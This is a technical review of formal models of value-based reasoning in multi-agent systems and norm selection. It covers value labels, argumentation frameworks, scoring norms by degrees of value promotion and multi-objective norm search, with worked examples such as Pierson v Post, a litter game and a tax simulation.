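Sometimes the two states do not determine the label. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Tom, who enjoys fishing, and Dick, who doesn't. Whichever of them fishes, the pair end up with fish, so δ has to give both moves the same label for pleasure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add a second function, ε, which labels the joint action. It can return + for pleasure when Tom fishes but not when Dick does.

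The earliest version of the model included no explanation for its labels. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later replaced them with rules that connect values to goals. Under one possible rule, a move promotes a value if some goal is false before the move and true after it. A move leaves a value unaffected unless a rule marks the value as promoted or demoted.

They illustrate the rules with two women, Mary and Jane, who are each offered a job in Australia. The job would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners in Britain. Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, and Mary's is that separation demotes it, so Jane gives the move a + for happiness and Mary gives it a –. The women can therefore disagree about the job even if they rank their values identically. Because the rules are explicit, Mary can challenge Jane's label by asking whether Jane will really be happy so far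 away. If each convinces the other, they accept two rules that label the move in opposite ways, so they also need a priority between the rules. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that this priority could come from loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about avoiding losses than making gains.

### From labels to reasons

An agent turns labels into reasons by using an argument scheme, a template for one kind of argument. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a version in which the agent argues that we should perform an action in the present circumstances to achieve new circumstances, which will realise a goal and so promote a value. The conclusion is presumptive, meaning it stands until someone raises an objection the agent cannot answer. A list of 17 critical questions covers the possible objections, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes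 another value.

The last critical question is whether other agents' actions could bring about a different state. Cart A's argument for going, which is based on the value of progress, is open to this objection because B may go too.

The original scheme looked only one move ahead. *Taking the Long View* extends it to later moves and distinguishes twelve numbered reasons, with an N after the number if the reason is against acting. Four of them, for a goal φ and a value v, are:

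- R3: take part in this joint action, because it will make φ true and so promote v
- R7: take part, because it will make it possible to achieve φ on the next move and so promote v
- R8N: do not take part, because φ may then become false on the next move, which would demote v
- R9: take part, because the action itself promotes v (R9N is the corresponding reason against)

The difference between R3 and R7 matters in the paper's chess example. A player can force a draw immediately by repeating moves, which saves time. A safe line takes longer, but still leads to a draw if the opponent plays correctly and to a simple win if the opponent makes a mistake. A third, adventurous line is exciting but could end in a win or a loss.

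If the player looks only one move ahead, the safe line seems pointless because it only wastes time (R9N). Looking two moves ahead gives the player a reason to choose it, since it may lead to a satisfying win (R7) at no risk. The adventurous line offers the same chance of satisfaction but risks dissatisfaction (R8N) and regret at having passed up a draw. What the player should do depends on how they rank time, excitement, satisfaction and avoiding regret, and on how confident they are of outplaying the opponent.

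Some kinds of reason are stronger than others. One of the twelve reasons applies when a move risks a later loss that the agent still has a chance to prevent, and another, R5N, applies when the loss becomes inevitable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that this difference could decide between arguments that appeal to the same value, which a ranking of values cannot do, but they leave the idea for future work.

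### How a ranking of values settles an argument

An agent with reasons on both sides needs a way to decide which arguments to accept. Bench-Capon's method builds on a model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It does not represent what the arguments are about. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the agent may accept either one, but the framework gives no grounds for choosing between them.

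Bench-Capon observes in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that moral and legal disputes often depend on the relative importance of values, which this model leaves out. One person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Neither is likely to withdraw. Each may accept that the other has a good argument but still think it appeals to a less important value.

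A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) consists of Dung's arguments and attacks, a set of values, a function that assigns a value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values. The term "audience" comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on the people it addresses.

One argument defeats another for an audience if it attacks the other and the audience does not prefer the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. So an attack succeeds if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has not ranked their values. An audience can reasonably hold a set of arguments if no member defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. Such a set is a preferred extension if no more arguments can be added without breaking one of these conditions.

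Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 New York case. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson intercepted it, killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone does not give the hunter a right to an animal, which keeps the law clear. Another was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, which encourages the useful activity of hunting vermin. These arguments attack each other, so in Dung's framework either could win. The court found for Pierson, which fits a preference for clarity, while the minority opinion put the useful activity first.

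The ranking gives each audience a single answer provided that no cycle of attacks lies within one value. In that case, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it contains at least one argument. The proof runs as follows:

1. Every cycle contains arguments with at least two values. Take the value that the audience ranks lowest.
2. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with this value attacks one with a higher value. That attack fails.
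3. Deleting the failed attacks therefore breaks every cycle.
4. Without cycles, some arguments have no attackers. Accept them, reject the arguments they defeat, and repeat with whatever remains until every argument has a verdict.

This procedure runs in polynomial time. However, the proof requires the audience to have ranked the values in each cycle, because attacks between unranked values succeed in both directions.

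Some arguments are accepted under every ranking of values. Suppose arguments 1 and 2 appeal to safety and argument 3 to fairness, and that 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3 and 3 attacks 1. If fairness ranks higher, 2's attack on 3 fails, so 3 is accepted. If safety ranks higher, 3's attack on 1 fails, and 1 then defeats 2, the only argument that attacks 3. Argument 3 is accepted either way, and Bench-Capon calls such an argument objectively acceptable. In Dung's framework, none of the three could be accepted. Finding objectively acceptable arguments can be hard, since deciding whether a given argument is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete.

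Atkinson and Bench-Capon also discuss how a government might reduce road deaths in Britain. Speed cameras would save lives but intrude on drivers' privacy, which demotes freedom. Educating drivers would save lives but cost money. If cameras would in fact make drivers slow down, and slower driving would reduce deaths, the choice depends on the ranking:

| Ranking, highest first | Policy |
|---|---|
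| budget, life, freedom | install cameras |
| freedom, life, budget | educate drivers |
| budget, freedom, life | do neither |

If life ranks highest, both policies have an undefeated argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then choose education, because it also respects freedom.

When several agents act at once, a sensible ranking of values can still leave them deadlocked. In another example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, two trains run on circular tracks that pass through the same narrow tunnel. Each train has an argument for entering, based on progress, and one for waiting, based on safety. If both rank safety first, both wait forever. One solution is to change a label so that, for the eastbound train, entering the tunnel counts as progress only when it is certain to be safe. The eastbound train then has no argument for entering while the westbound train might enter. If the westbound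 train knows this, it can enter without risking a crash. The designer of a norm system would more likely have given one train priority.

### Moves with several labels

A single move often affects several values. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) judge the move by the most preferred of these values. If cart A's fastest route promotes progress but demotes quiet and energy saving, and progress ranks highest of the three, the route counts as good. They acknowledge that one should compare whole sets of values, and that degrees of promotion might also be desirable, but they see no consensus yet on how best to do either.

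The rule needs a way to break ties, as a river-crossing puzzle shows. A farmer has to take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that can carry only him and one of them at a time. Without him there, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, the farmer values his possessions most, then progress, then his dog's company. He can solve the puzzle by choosing the best-labelled move each time, without planning ahead.

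After taking the chicken across and returning alone, he can row either the seeds or the dog. Both promote progress, his most preferred value, so they tie on it. He takes the dog because this also promotes companionship. Later he has to return the chicken, which sets progress back, though less than returning to an earlier state would. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent this difference by giving "rowing something back" its own, lower place in the ranking. The labels have no degrees, but a designer can sometimes imitate degrees by splitting a value in two.

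### The ant and the grasshopper

So far, agents have used values to make individual choices. Bench-Capon and Modgil use values to justify norms, and argue that an agent that can do this can also work out when it should break one. Their main example combines Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper with the parable of the prodigal son. In the fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings. In winter, the ant refuses to share its food and the grasshopper dies. In the parable, a son wastes his inheritance, and his father forgives him and takes him back.

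Both stories fit the same transition system. A state has five entries: whether the ant is alive, whether the grasshopper is alive, how much food each has (0 for none, 1 for enough, 2 for plenty), and whether it is summer. The first state, q1, is 11001, meaning both are alive, neither has any food stored and it is summer. The ant and the grasshopper can each work or play.

If the ant and the grasshopper both work, they reach winter with plenty of food (11220). The food will not keep through the summer, so they finish it in a feast at the end of winter and return to q1. If both play, they starve. If only the ant works, they reach state q6, in which the grasshopper asks for food and the ant can give it or refuse. The values are life and pleasure, counted separately for each of them.

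In q1, each has four arguments about what to do:

- A: Don't play, because it puts your life at risk.
- B: Work, because it will let you enjoy yourself later (R7).
- C: Play, because playing is a pleasure (R9).
- D: Don't work, because working is unpleasant (R9N).

(Bench-Capon and Modgil classify A as R4N, the reason that an action fails to promote a value, but its wording fits R8N better.)

A and B favour work, and C and D favour play. Since these are the only options, each argument attacks both arguments on the other side. For an agent that prefers life to pleasure, A defeats C and D, and they cannot defeat A. This leaves A and B, so the agent should work. An agent that prefers pleasure to life gets no clear answer. B, C and D all appeal to its own pleasure, so they form cycles within a single value, and there are two preferred extensions, one for work and one for play. The labels don't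 indicate whether a summer of singing is more enjoyable than a feast.

Bench-Capon and Modgil's first norm forbids play. Bench-Capon argues in an earlier paper, *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, that the three main types of ethical theory all support this norm. A consequentialist would point out that starvation follows if both play. A deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, would say that nobody could want everyone to play. In virtue ethics, the third type, a virtuous agent would prefer life to pleasure.

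An agent may still be tempted to play, because it will survive if the other works and is generous. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish them. In q6, the available punishment is to withhold food, so they add a second norm that forbids giving food to an agent who played.

This norm is harder to justify. The ant has a reason to refuse, because giving away food reduces its own pleasure, and a reason to give, because the grasshopper will die if the ant refuses. With just these values, the ant can refuse only if it ranks its own pleasure above another's life, which looks selfish.

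Bench-Capon and Modgil solve the problem by adding justice as a value. Refusing promotes justice, since the grasshopper chose not to work and now wants to live off someone who did. If justice ranks above the grasshopper's life, the ant should refuse. They concede that a simple consequentialist would find this hard to accept, because the grasshopper dies.

They then add mercy, which giving promotes, and rank it above justice. Abolishing the second norm would let the grasshopper play every summer at the ant's expense, so they replace it with two new norms: an agent may give food only once, and it must grant the first request. This makes room for mercy while respecting justice from the second offence onwards. The state must now include another entry to record past violations. The example of the producer with two consumers needed a similar memory, but there it was part of the norm system.

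The resulting society survives but is rather grim, because the pleasure of feasting only makes up for the unpleasantness of work and the norms leave nobody any choice. To allow for a better society, Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish bodily pleasure from culture and frivolity, and play that produces culture from play that doesn't. If some agents are powerful enough to demand food, a new norm forbids them to take more than the surplus. Once there is money, another norm requires everyone to honour agreements, which promotes honesty. The ranking is then life, honesty, culture, generosity, deference, justice, pleasure, frivolity. These later societies are only sketches, without a full transition system.

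The method is more useful for explaining norms than for choosing between them. Bench-Capon and Modgil introduce justice as a value because it justifies refusing food, and they suggest that the parable's lesson is to rank mercy above it. With both values, an ant could defend either norm by choosing a suitable ranking. The labels show which ranking each norm depends on, but someone still has to argue for that ranking.

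### Checking labels along a plan

Choosing one action at a time can be awkward for an agent whose goal is several steps away. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) applies the labels to whole plans instead. Its model has a single agent, whose actions always have the same result in the same state. The agent ranks its values, with ties allowed. A modal logic with operators for what is true after an action expresses what a plan achieves and which values it affects.

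The basic formula □α φ means that φ is true after action α, and a string of these operators describes a plan. Luo and colleagues add a way to express that a plan promotes a value v. This holds in a state if performing the plan's actions in order from that state leads to the goal and at least one step promotes v. They define demotion in the same way, so one plan can promote and demote the same value at different steps.

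In their example, a robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then privacy. It can take three routes:

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| along the path, then across the road away from the crossing | privacy | safety |
| along the path, over the crossing, then through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

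Each promoted value gives an ordinary argument for the plan, and each demoted value gives a blocking argument against it. Ordinary arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do ordinary and blocking arguments about the same plan. As in a VAF, an attack fails if the attacked argument's value is preferred to the attacking argument's value.

The robot should take the third route. The water gives rise to a blocking argument based on good condition, which defeats the privacy argument for this route. But the safety argument for the route defeats this blocking argument. The safety argument also defeats the privacy argument for crossing the road elsewhere, which the blocking argument about safety already defeats.

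Luo and colleagues chose argumentation to avoid what they call the order lifting problem, which is how to turn a ranking of single values into a ranking of plans that affect several values. They consider no existing solution ultimately correct. They also prove that all the accepted ordinary arguments in an extension support the same plan, so the agent is never told to follow two plans at once. In practice, the highest-ranked value still tends to determine the choice. If one argument is based on a value that outranks the values behind all the others, the agent accepts it, much as under Bench-Capon and Modgil's rule.

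Under this method, a plan that only demotes values has no ordinary argument in its favour, because reaching the goal does not count as a reason by itself. For example, if a closed road left only the route through the garden, the set of optimal plans would be empty, even though the robot's user needs the medicine. A designer could fix this by adding health as a value that the last step promotes, but would have to remember to do so, because the formal goal is only to arrive at the pharmacy.

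### The case for labels

The main practical advantage of labels is that people can supply them. Most people can say that cutting through a garden is bad for the neighbour's privacy, but far fewer could put a number on the harm. The pharmacy example needs only five marks and a ranking of three values. With numbers, someone would also have to decide how much loss of privacy is as bad as the robot getting wet.

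Atkinson and colleagues used the same form of argument in PARMENIDES, a software tool for consulting the public on government policy. The tool presented a policy in terms of the current situation, the intended results and the values it would serve. Users then worked through critical questions, which could distinguish people who doubted the policy would work from those who objected to its values.

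Labels also help to identify the source of a disagreement. In the income tax dispute, both sides can agree on what the tax would do and accept each other's arguments, so they must differ in how they rank equality and enterprise. Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw here on the philosopher John Searle, who held that perfectly rational and well-informed people can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Other disputes don't depend on ranking. Mary and Jane disagree about a label, and opponents of speed cameras may doubt that cameras save lives.

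Some evidence suggests that rankings can account for how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would offer almost nothing and accept any offer. In a review of 37 papers, the average offer was 40 percent. Across 15 small-scale societies, mean offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent.

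In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, a player who receives an insulting offer accepts it if they rank their own money above their own contentment, and otherwise refuses it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that three rankings, for cooperative, commercial and solitary ways of life, gave results very close to those from the 15 societies. Those data had been public for years, and matching them is a weaker test of the model than predicting new results.

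Marks also avoid false precision. The conclusion that the government should install cameras follows from the marks and the ranking, however many lives are saved or however much privacy is lost. This is an advantage when nobody knows those amounts, but a weakness when they are known and matter to the decision. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Taking the Long View* that δ and ε could return a specific number instead of a sign.

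## Values as degrees of promotion

Much of the research that puts numbers on values concerns a regulator, such as a city council or the designer of an online community. The regulator must use a ranking of values to decide which norms to enact from a list of candidates. These lists can be long. Madrid's participation website was hosting more than two thousand citizen proposals when Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues posed the problem in 2017. Their solution recorded only which values each norm promotes. Some of the same researchers soon added degrees, because a norm can also demote a value, either slightly or severely.

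### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Candidate norms can clash or overlap, so Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues record three relations between them. Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible, and substitutable if either can replace the other. One norm generalises another if it covers all the same cases and more. A norm system is sound if it contains no clashing or redundant norms. In their airport example, a sound system cannot contain both a norm obliging all passengers to fill in a form and a separate norm obliging the locals to do so.

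To compare sound systems, they turn the ranking of values into numbers. The lowest value is worth 1, and each higher value is worth 1 more than all the values below it combined, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the total worth of the values it promotes, and a norm system's score is the sum of its norms' scores.

Since every norm promotes at least one value and cannot demote any, each adds at least 1 to the total. It follows, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove, that a norm system always scores higher than any smaller system it contains. As far as values are concerned, the only reason to leave a norm out is that it clashes with another or duplicates it. (The full model also lets the regulator weigh the cost of norms, which can count against them.)

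In the airport example, suppose society ranks free movement above safety and assigns them worths of 2 and 1. Letting everyone cross the border freely scores 2. The best sound norm systems combine this permission with a form for one group, either locals or visitors, and score 3. The form raises the score even though it presumably hinders free movement, the higher-ranked value.

*Ethics in norm decision making* (Serramia, 2018) gives each pair of a norm and a value a number from –1 (total demotion) to 1 (total promotion). It uses degrees because some norms demote a value more than others do. For example, permitting someone to build on a park demotes ecology less than permitting someone to cut down a large forest.

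Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, apply these numbers to the airport. Free passage now totally promotes free movement and totally demotes safety, and the norms about passports and forms do the opposite. If free movement is still worth 2 and safety 1, free passage scores 2 – 1 = 1, and each of the other norms scores 1 – 2 = –1. The best system is then free passage alone, as it is whenever free movement is worth more than safety. But the paper still lists the two old combinations with a form as the best systems, which contradicts its own numbers.

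The calculation is manageable even for long lists of norms. With 5,000 candidate norms and randomly assigned links to values, an ordinary desktop computer found the best system in a median of 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds without values. But every link in this test had a degree of 1, so the test did not include demotion.

### From judging actions to scoring norms

In the 2018 model, the regulator has to supply a degree for every norm and value. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, calculate the degrees from judgements about the actions that the norms regulate. They represent each value v by two functions:

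- α⁺(a) is how praiseworthy it is, from the standpoint of v, to perform action a.
- α⁻(a) is how praiseworthy it is not to perform it.

Both functions return a number between –1 and 1, and a negative number means the conduct is blameworthy. The two numbers must not have the same sign, so α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0. Performing an action and skipping it therefore cannot both be praiseworthy, or both blameworthy, under the same value. This excludes dilemmas within a single value, such as when keeping a promise to one person means breaking a promise to another. An action can still be good under one value and bad under another.

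Apart from this condition, the two numbers are independent. Donating a kidney to a stranger might score 1 if performed and 0 if skipped, since it is admirable but nobody is at fault for not doing it. Paying for one's shopping might score 0 if performed and –1 if skipped. A single number for each action could not represent both patterns.

A norm promotion function, written here as φ(v, n), combines the two judgements into the degree to which norm n promotes value v, again between –1 and 1. Serramia and colleagues require it to have these properties:

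- It depends only on the norm's operator and the two judgements of the action.
- Obliging and permitting the same action never have opposite signs, and prohibiting it never has the same sign as either.
- If the action is neutral both to perform and to skip, every norm about it is neutral.
- If performing the action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it does not demote the value, and prohibiting it does not promote the value.
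- If performing the action is blameworthy, obliging or permitting it does not promote the value, and prohibiting it does not demote the value. Obliging it is also at least as bad as permitting it.

Many functions have these properties. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

- Obligation: φ = (α⁺(a) – α⁻(a)) / 2
- Permission: φ = k · (α⁺(a) – α⁻(a)) / 2
- Prohibition: φ = –(α⁺(a) – α⁻(a)) / 2

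The regulator chooses k, a number between 0 and 1. If k is 0, permissions never affect the result, and if k is 1, permitting an action counts as much as obliging it.

The formula gives an obligation the maximum of 1 only when the action is entirely good to perform and entirely bad to skip. If the action is entirely good to perform but neutral to skip, the obligation gets 0.5. Serramia and colleagues start from a stricter view in ethics, on which an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and also bad to skip. Under the linear formula, obliging people to donate a kidney promotes generosity by 0.5, while permitting it promotes generosity by 0.5k. A regulator who cared only about generosity would therefore do at least as well by making donation compulsory as by permitting it, and better whenever k is below 1. Only another value, such as bodily autonomy, could count against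 the obligation.

The last step is to combine the values. Each value v gets a number r(v), its relevance, which must be higher for more preferred values and equal for values that tie. The example function in the paper doubles at each rank, as in the 2017 model, though any other numbers that respect the ranking would be equally acceptable. The value alignment score of a norm system Ω is then

va(Ω) = Σₙ Σᵥ φ(v, n) · r(v)

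where the sums run over all the norms in Ω and all the values. A norm can now lower the score, so a larger system is no longer automatically better.

### The litter example

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which agents walk from one place to another and find litter in their way. An agent can kick the litter aside or carry it to a bin. The two values are civility and timeliness, and civility ranks higher. The judgements are:

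| Action | Civility: perform | Civility: skip | Timeliness: perform | Timeliness: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up litter in one's way | 0.8 | 0 | –0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean up all visible litter | 1 | 0 | –1 | 1 |
| Kick litter aside | –1 | 1 | 1 | –1 |

Not cleaning is neutral for civility because the litter isn't the agent's own. Kicking it aside is uncivil because it could spread the rubbish, block someone else's path or hurt them.

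The regulator is considering three norms: an obligation to clean up litter in one's way, an obligation to clean up all visible litter, and a permission to kick litter aside. For the first, the degree for civility is (0.8 – 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the degree for timeliness is (–0.5 – 0.5) / 2 = –0.5. Civility has a relevance of 2 and timeliness a relevance of 1, so the norm scores 0.4 × 2 – 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. With k set to 1, the results are:

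| Norm | Degree for civility | Degree for timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | 0.4 | –0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all visible litter | 0.5 | –1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | –1 | 1 | –1 |

The wider duty to clean promotes civility slightly more than the narrower one but wastes twice as much time. Its score is 0, so it is no better than having no norm.

These results depend heavily on the judgement that leaving litter is neutral. If a community considered leaving litter as bad as cleaning it up is good, the degrees for civility would double. The narrower duty would then score 1.1 and the wider one 1, so either would clearly improve on having no norm.

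A computer finds the best system by solving a binary integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can each be only 0 or 1. There is one variable for each candidate norm, which is 1 if the regulator enacts the norm and 0 if not. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the three litter norms in the order of the table. The task is to maximise 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ – x₃ under three constraints:

- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, because the wider duty already includes the narrower one
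- x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1, because permission to kick litter aside is incompatible with a duty to clean up litter in one's way
- x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, because the permission is incompatible with the wider duty too

The solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0, so the regulator should require agents to clean up only the litter in their way. Larger problems have the same form, with one constraint for each pair of norms that clash or overlap, and standard software can solve them.

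This works because the score is a sum, so a program can calculate each norm's contribution separately in advance. But one norm sometimes makes another more valuable. A duty to put litter in bins is worth more if there is also a duty to empty them, and the sum cannot reflect this. The score also does not reflect what happens after the regulator enacts the norms. An obligation that nobody obeys scores the same as one that everybody obeys, because the calculation uses only the judgement of the action.

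### An illustration with survey data

The litter judgements are invented, but Serramia and colleagues show where real ones might come from, using the 2017 wave of the European Values Study, a large survey. They compare Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic on two values, religion and permissiveness. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified.

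Serramia and colleagues divide the respondents in each country into those who consider religion important in their lives and those who do not. The first group's share of the sample is the relevance of religion, and the second group's share is the relevance of permissiveness. The judgement of adoption comes from a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and the judgement of divorce from a question about whether divorce can be justified. Serramia and colleagues rescale the answers to run from –1 to 1, then use the religious group's answers as the judgements under religion and the other group's as the judgements under permissiveness.

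| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Religion's judgement of adoption | 0.44 | –0.64 | –0.09 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | 0.61 | –0.58 | 0.12 |
| Religion's judgement of divorce | 0.56 | –0.33 | 0.01 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | 0.76 | –0.18 | 0.32 |
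| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | –0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | –0.29 | 0.25 |

The survey has no questions about not adopting or not divorcing, so the method relies on the assumption that skipping an action is exactly as bad as performing it is good. With k set to 1, the score for prohibiting an action is then the negative of the score for permitting it. The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

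Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough, because people can agree on the ranking and still understand the values differently. Permissiveness ranks first in both Sweden and the Czech Republic, but religious Swedes judge adoption favourably and religious Czechs judge it slightly unfavourably. Sweden and Albania differ more, with religious Swedes judging both adoption and divorce more favourably than non-religious Albanians do.

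The illustration is a weak test of the method, though, because the two values barely affect the scores. The regulator could have reached the same recommendations without asking anyone about religion. Multiplying each group's average answer by the group's share of the sample and adding the results gives the average answer of the whole sample. The score for permitting adoption is therefore just the sample's average opinion of homosexual couples as parents, apart from small differences if some people skipped a question.

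"Permissiveness" is also an odd name for the second value in Albania, where it counts against both adoption and divorce. The number measures the opinions of people who do not consider religion important. Serramia and colleagues say they chose these values only to illustrate the method. A better test would be to ask people how far each action serves or harms a named value, separately from whether they approve of the action.

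### Objections to adding up degrees

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, three of the researchers behind the 2018 model, argue in *Value-aligned AI* that degrees are hard to supply and can bias the selection. They also object that several "mediocre" norms, which promote only less important values, can together outscore a norm that promotes the most important one. Suppose there are three values, worth 4, 2 and 1. A norm that fully promotes only the top value scores 4, while five norms that each fully promote only the bottom value score 5 together. If the first norm is incompatible with the other five, the regulator has to drop it. The doubling numbers don't prevent this, because they limit how much the lower values are worth but not how many norms can promote them.

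*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) avoids both problems by going back to recording only whether a norm promotes a value. It ranks norms first by whether they promote the most important value, then by whether they promote the next most important, and so on. It compares norm systems in the same way, starting with the best norms in each. In a small example, norm 1 promotes the more important of two values, norms 2 and 3 promote the other, and norms 1 and 2 are incompatible. Every system with norm 1 ranks above every system without it, and the best sound system consists of norms 1 and 3.

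Under this method, no number of norms that promote only lesser values can displace a norm that promotes the top value. But even a small gain for the top value also outweighs any gain for the others, however large. The method can no longer represent harm, although the researchers suggest one could add labels for several grades of promotion and demotion.

The 2023 method uses numbers again and only partly resolves these criticisms. The regulator still has to supply two judgements for each action and value. This makes 12 numbers in the litter example, where entering the norms' degrees directly would take six. The judgements save work only if there are several candidate norms about the same action, since the same two numbers then determine all their degrees. The judgements also keep those degrees consistent, so that obliging and forbidding an action cannot both promote the same value. Serramia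 and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also assume that the regulator already knows the society's value system and has a list of candidate norms.

### Degrees in an agent's own decisions

An individual agent can use degrees of promotion to choose what to do. Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, give each option a level for how far it promotes each value. Levels start at 0, which means that the option doesn't promote the value at all, and stay below 1 because no option can promote a value completely.

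Zurek's earlier model had no numbers, so someone had to specify in advance which options promoted a value more than others, and often which combinations of levels were preferable to others. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten values already form more than a thousand sets. With numbers, a program can calculate these comparisons.

The levels can come from the physical settings of a device. In one example, smart glasses take photographs and must back them up on a server. The options differ in encryption, image compression and network speed. AES encryption with a 256-bit key promotes security to a level of 0.999, while a 128-bit key promotes it to only 0.499. Low compression promotes quality to 0.8 and high compression to 0.2. Zurek and Mokkas suggest that machine learning could produce the functions that assign these levels, given enough examples of options with suitable levels.

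The importance of a value may also depend on how far an option promotes it. Someone who wants to run an application on a phone may care more about a fast connection than about the battery until the battery is nearly empty. Zurek and Mokkas therefore use weight functions instead of fixed weights. In their battery example, the weighted level rises steeply, from 0.02 to 0.42, as the charge goes from 20 to 45 percent, and much more slowly below and above this range.

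To compare options that promote different values, they combine the weighted levels. For two levels a and b, the combined level is a + b – ab. If there is a third value, the agent combines its level with this result in the same way, and the order makes no difference. Suppose you could stay at home and work, which promotes productivity to 0.5 and saving money to 0.4, or go to a party, which promotes fun to 0.6 and contact with friends to 0.4:

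- Home: 0.5 + 0.4 – 0.2 = 0.7
- Party: 0.6 + 0.4 – 0.24 = 0.76

Going to the party is therefore the better option. The formula keeps the total below 1 because each value adds less when the others are already high, so it can favour an option that promotes one value strongly over one that promotes two values moderately. For example, a single level of 0.9 ranks above two levels of 0.6, which combine to 0.84. A plain sum would reverse that ranking, giving 0.9 and 1.2.

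Zurek and Mokkas prove that promoting an additional value always raises the combined level. If staying at home also promoted sleep to 0.25, its total would rise to 0.775, so the model would favor staying in. The model has no negative levels, so the money you spend at the party doesn't count directly against going. It matters only because going promotes saving less than staying at home does. Likewise, in the 2017 model of norm selection, a norm could fail to promote a value but could not demote it.

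### Searching for norms that serve several values

Most of these methods combine the values into one total before making a choice. It is also possible to leave the values separate and look for good compromises. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, do this for norms with adjustable details, such as the rate of a tax. They treat each value as an objective to maximise, which fits Sileno and Zurek's view that values are naturally a matter of optimisation. (Others apply the idea to agents that learn: Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, design environments in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while pursuing its own objective.)

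One solution dominates another if it promotes every value at least as much and at least one value more. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always means promoting some value less. Riad and colleagues search for the Pareto front with evolutionary algorithms, which start with random solutions and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. The agents then vote on which solution to adopt.

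They tested the method on a simulated society of 200 citizens in five equally large wealth groups. The government collects taxes, catches some of the people who evade them, and shares out the money. It can adjust each group's tax rate and share of the money, the proportion of evaders it catches and the size of the fine. There are five values:

- The government values equality, which is higher when wealth is more evenly spread.
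- The middle group values fairness, which is higher when more of the tax evaders are in the poorest group.
- The richest group values having a large share of all wealth.
- The second-richest group values gaining a large part of the money that the government shares out.
- The poorest group values paying a low rate of tax.

The second-poorest group has no value of its own. Riad and colleagues ran four algorithms 30 times each, first with only equality and fairness and then with all five values. They measured how far the solutions lay from the worst possible outcome. With two values, the algorithm NSGA-II had the best average, two others were statistically tied with it, and MOMBI2 did very badly. With five values, MOMBI2 and MOEA/DD tied for first, and NSGA-II came last. An algorithm that works well for two values may therefore be a poor choice for five.

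With two values, the method found a solution that scored 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality. Earlier searches that maximised one value at a time had found one solution that scored 0.93 for fairness and 0.59 for equality, and another that scored 0 for fairness and 0.95 for equality. The new solution is a compromise, since each earlier one scores higher on one of the two values, although Riad and colleagues describe their results as better.

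The comparison isn't quite fair either, because the published solution breaks the limits that the paper sets for the norms. The government is supposed to catch at most half of the evaders, but in this solution it catches 91.72 percent. The five groups' shares of the money should add up to 100 percent but add up to about 276 percent. The solution for five values has the same faults.

In the vote, each citizen picks one of the adjustable details at random and gives most weight to solutions in which it is high. This makes sense for a group's share of the money but not for the tax rate, because a citizen who picks the tax rate votes, according to the paper's description, for a high tax on their own group. This may help explain why, in the winning solution for five values, the poorest group pays 70.54 percent, the highest rate of any group, although it wants to pay as little tax as possible.

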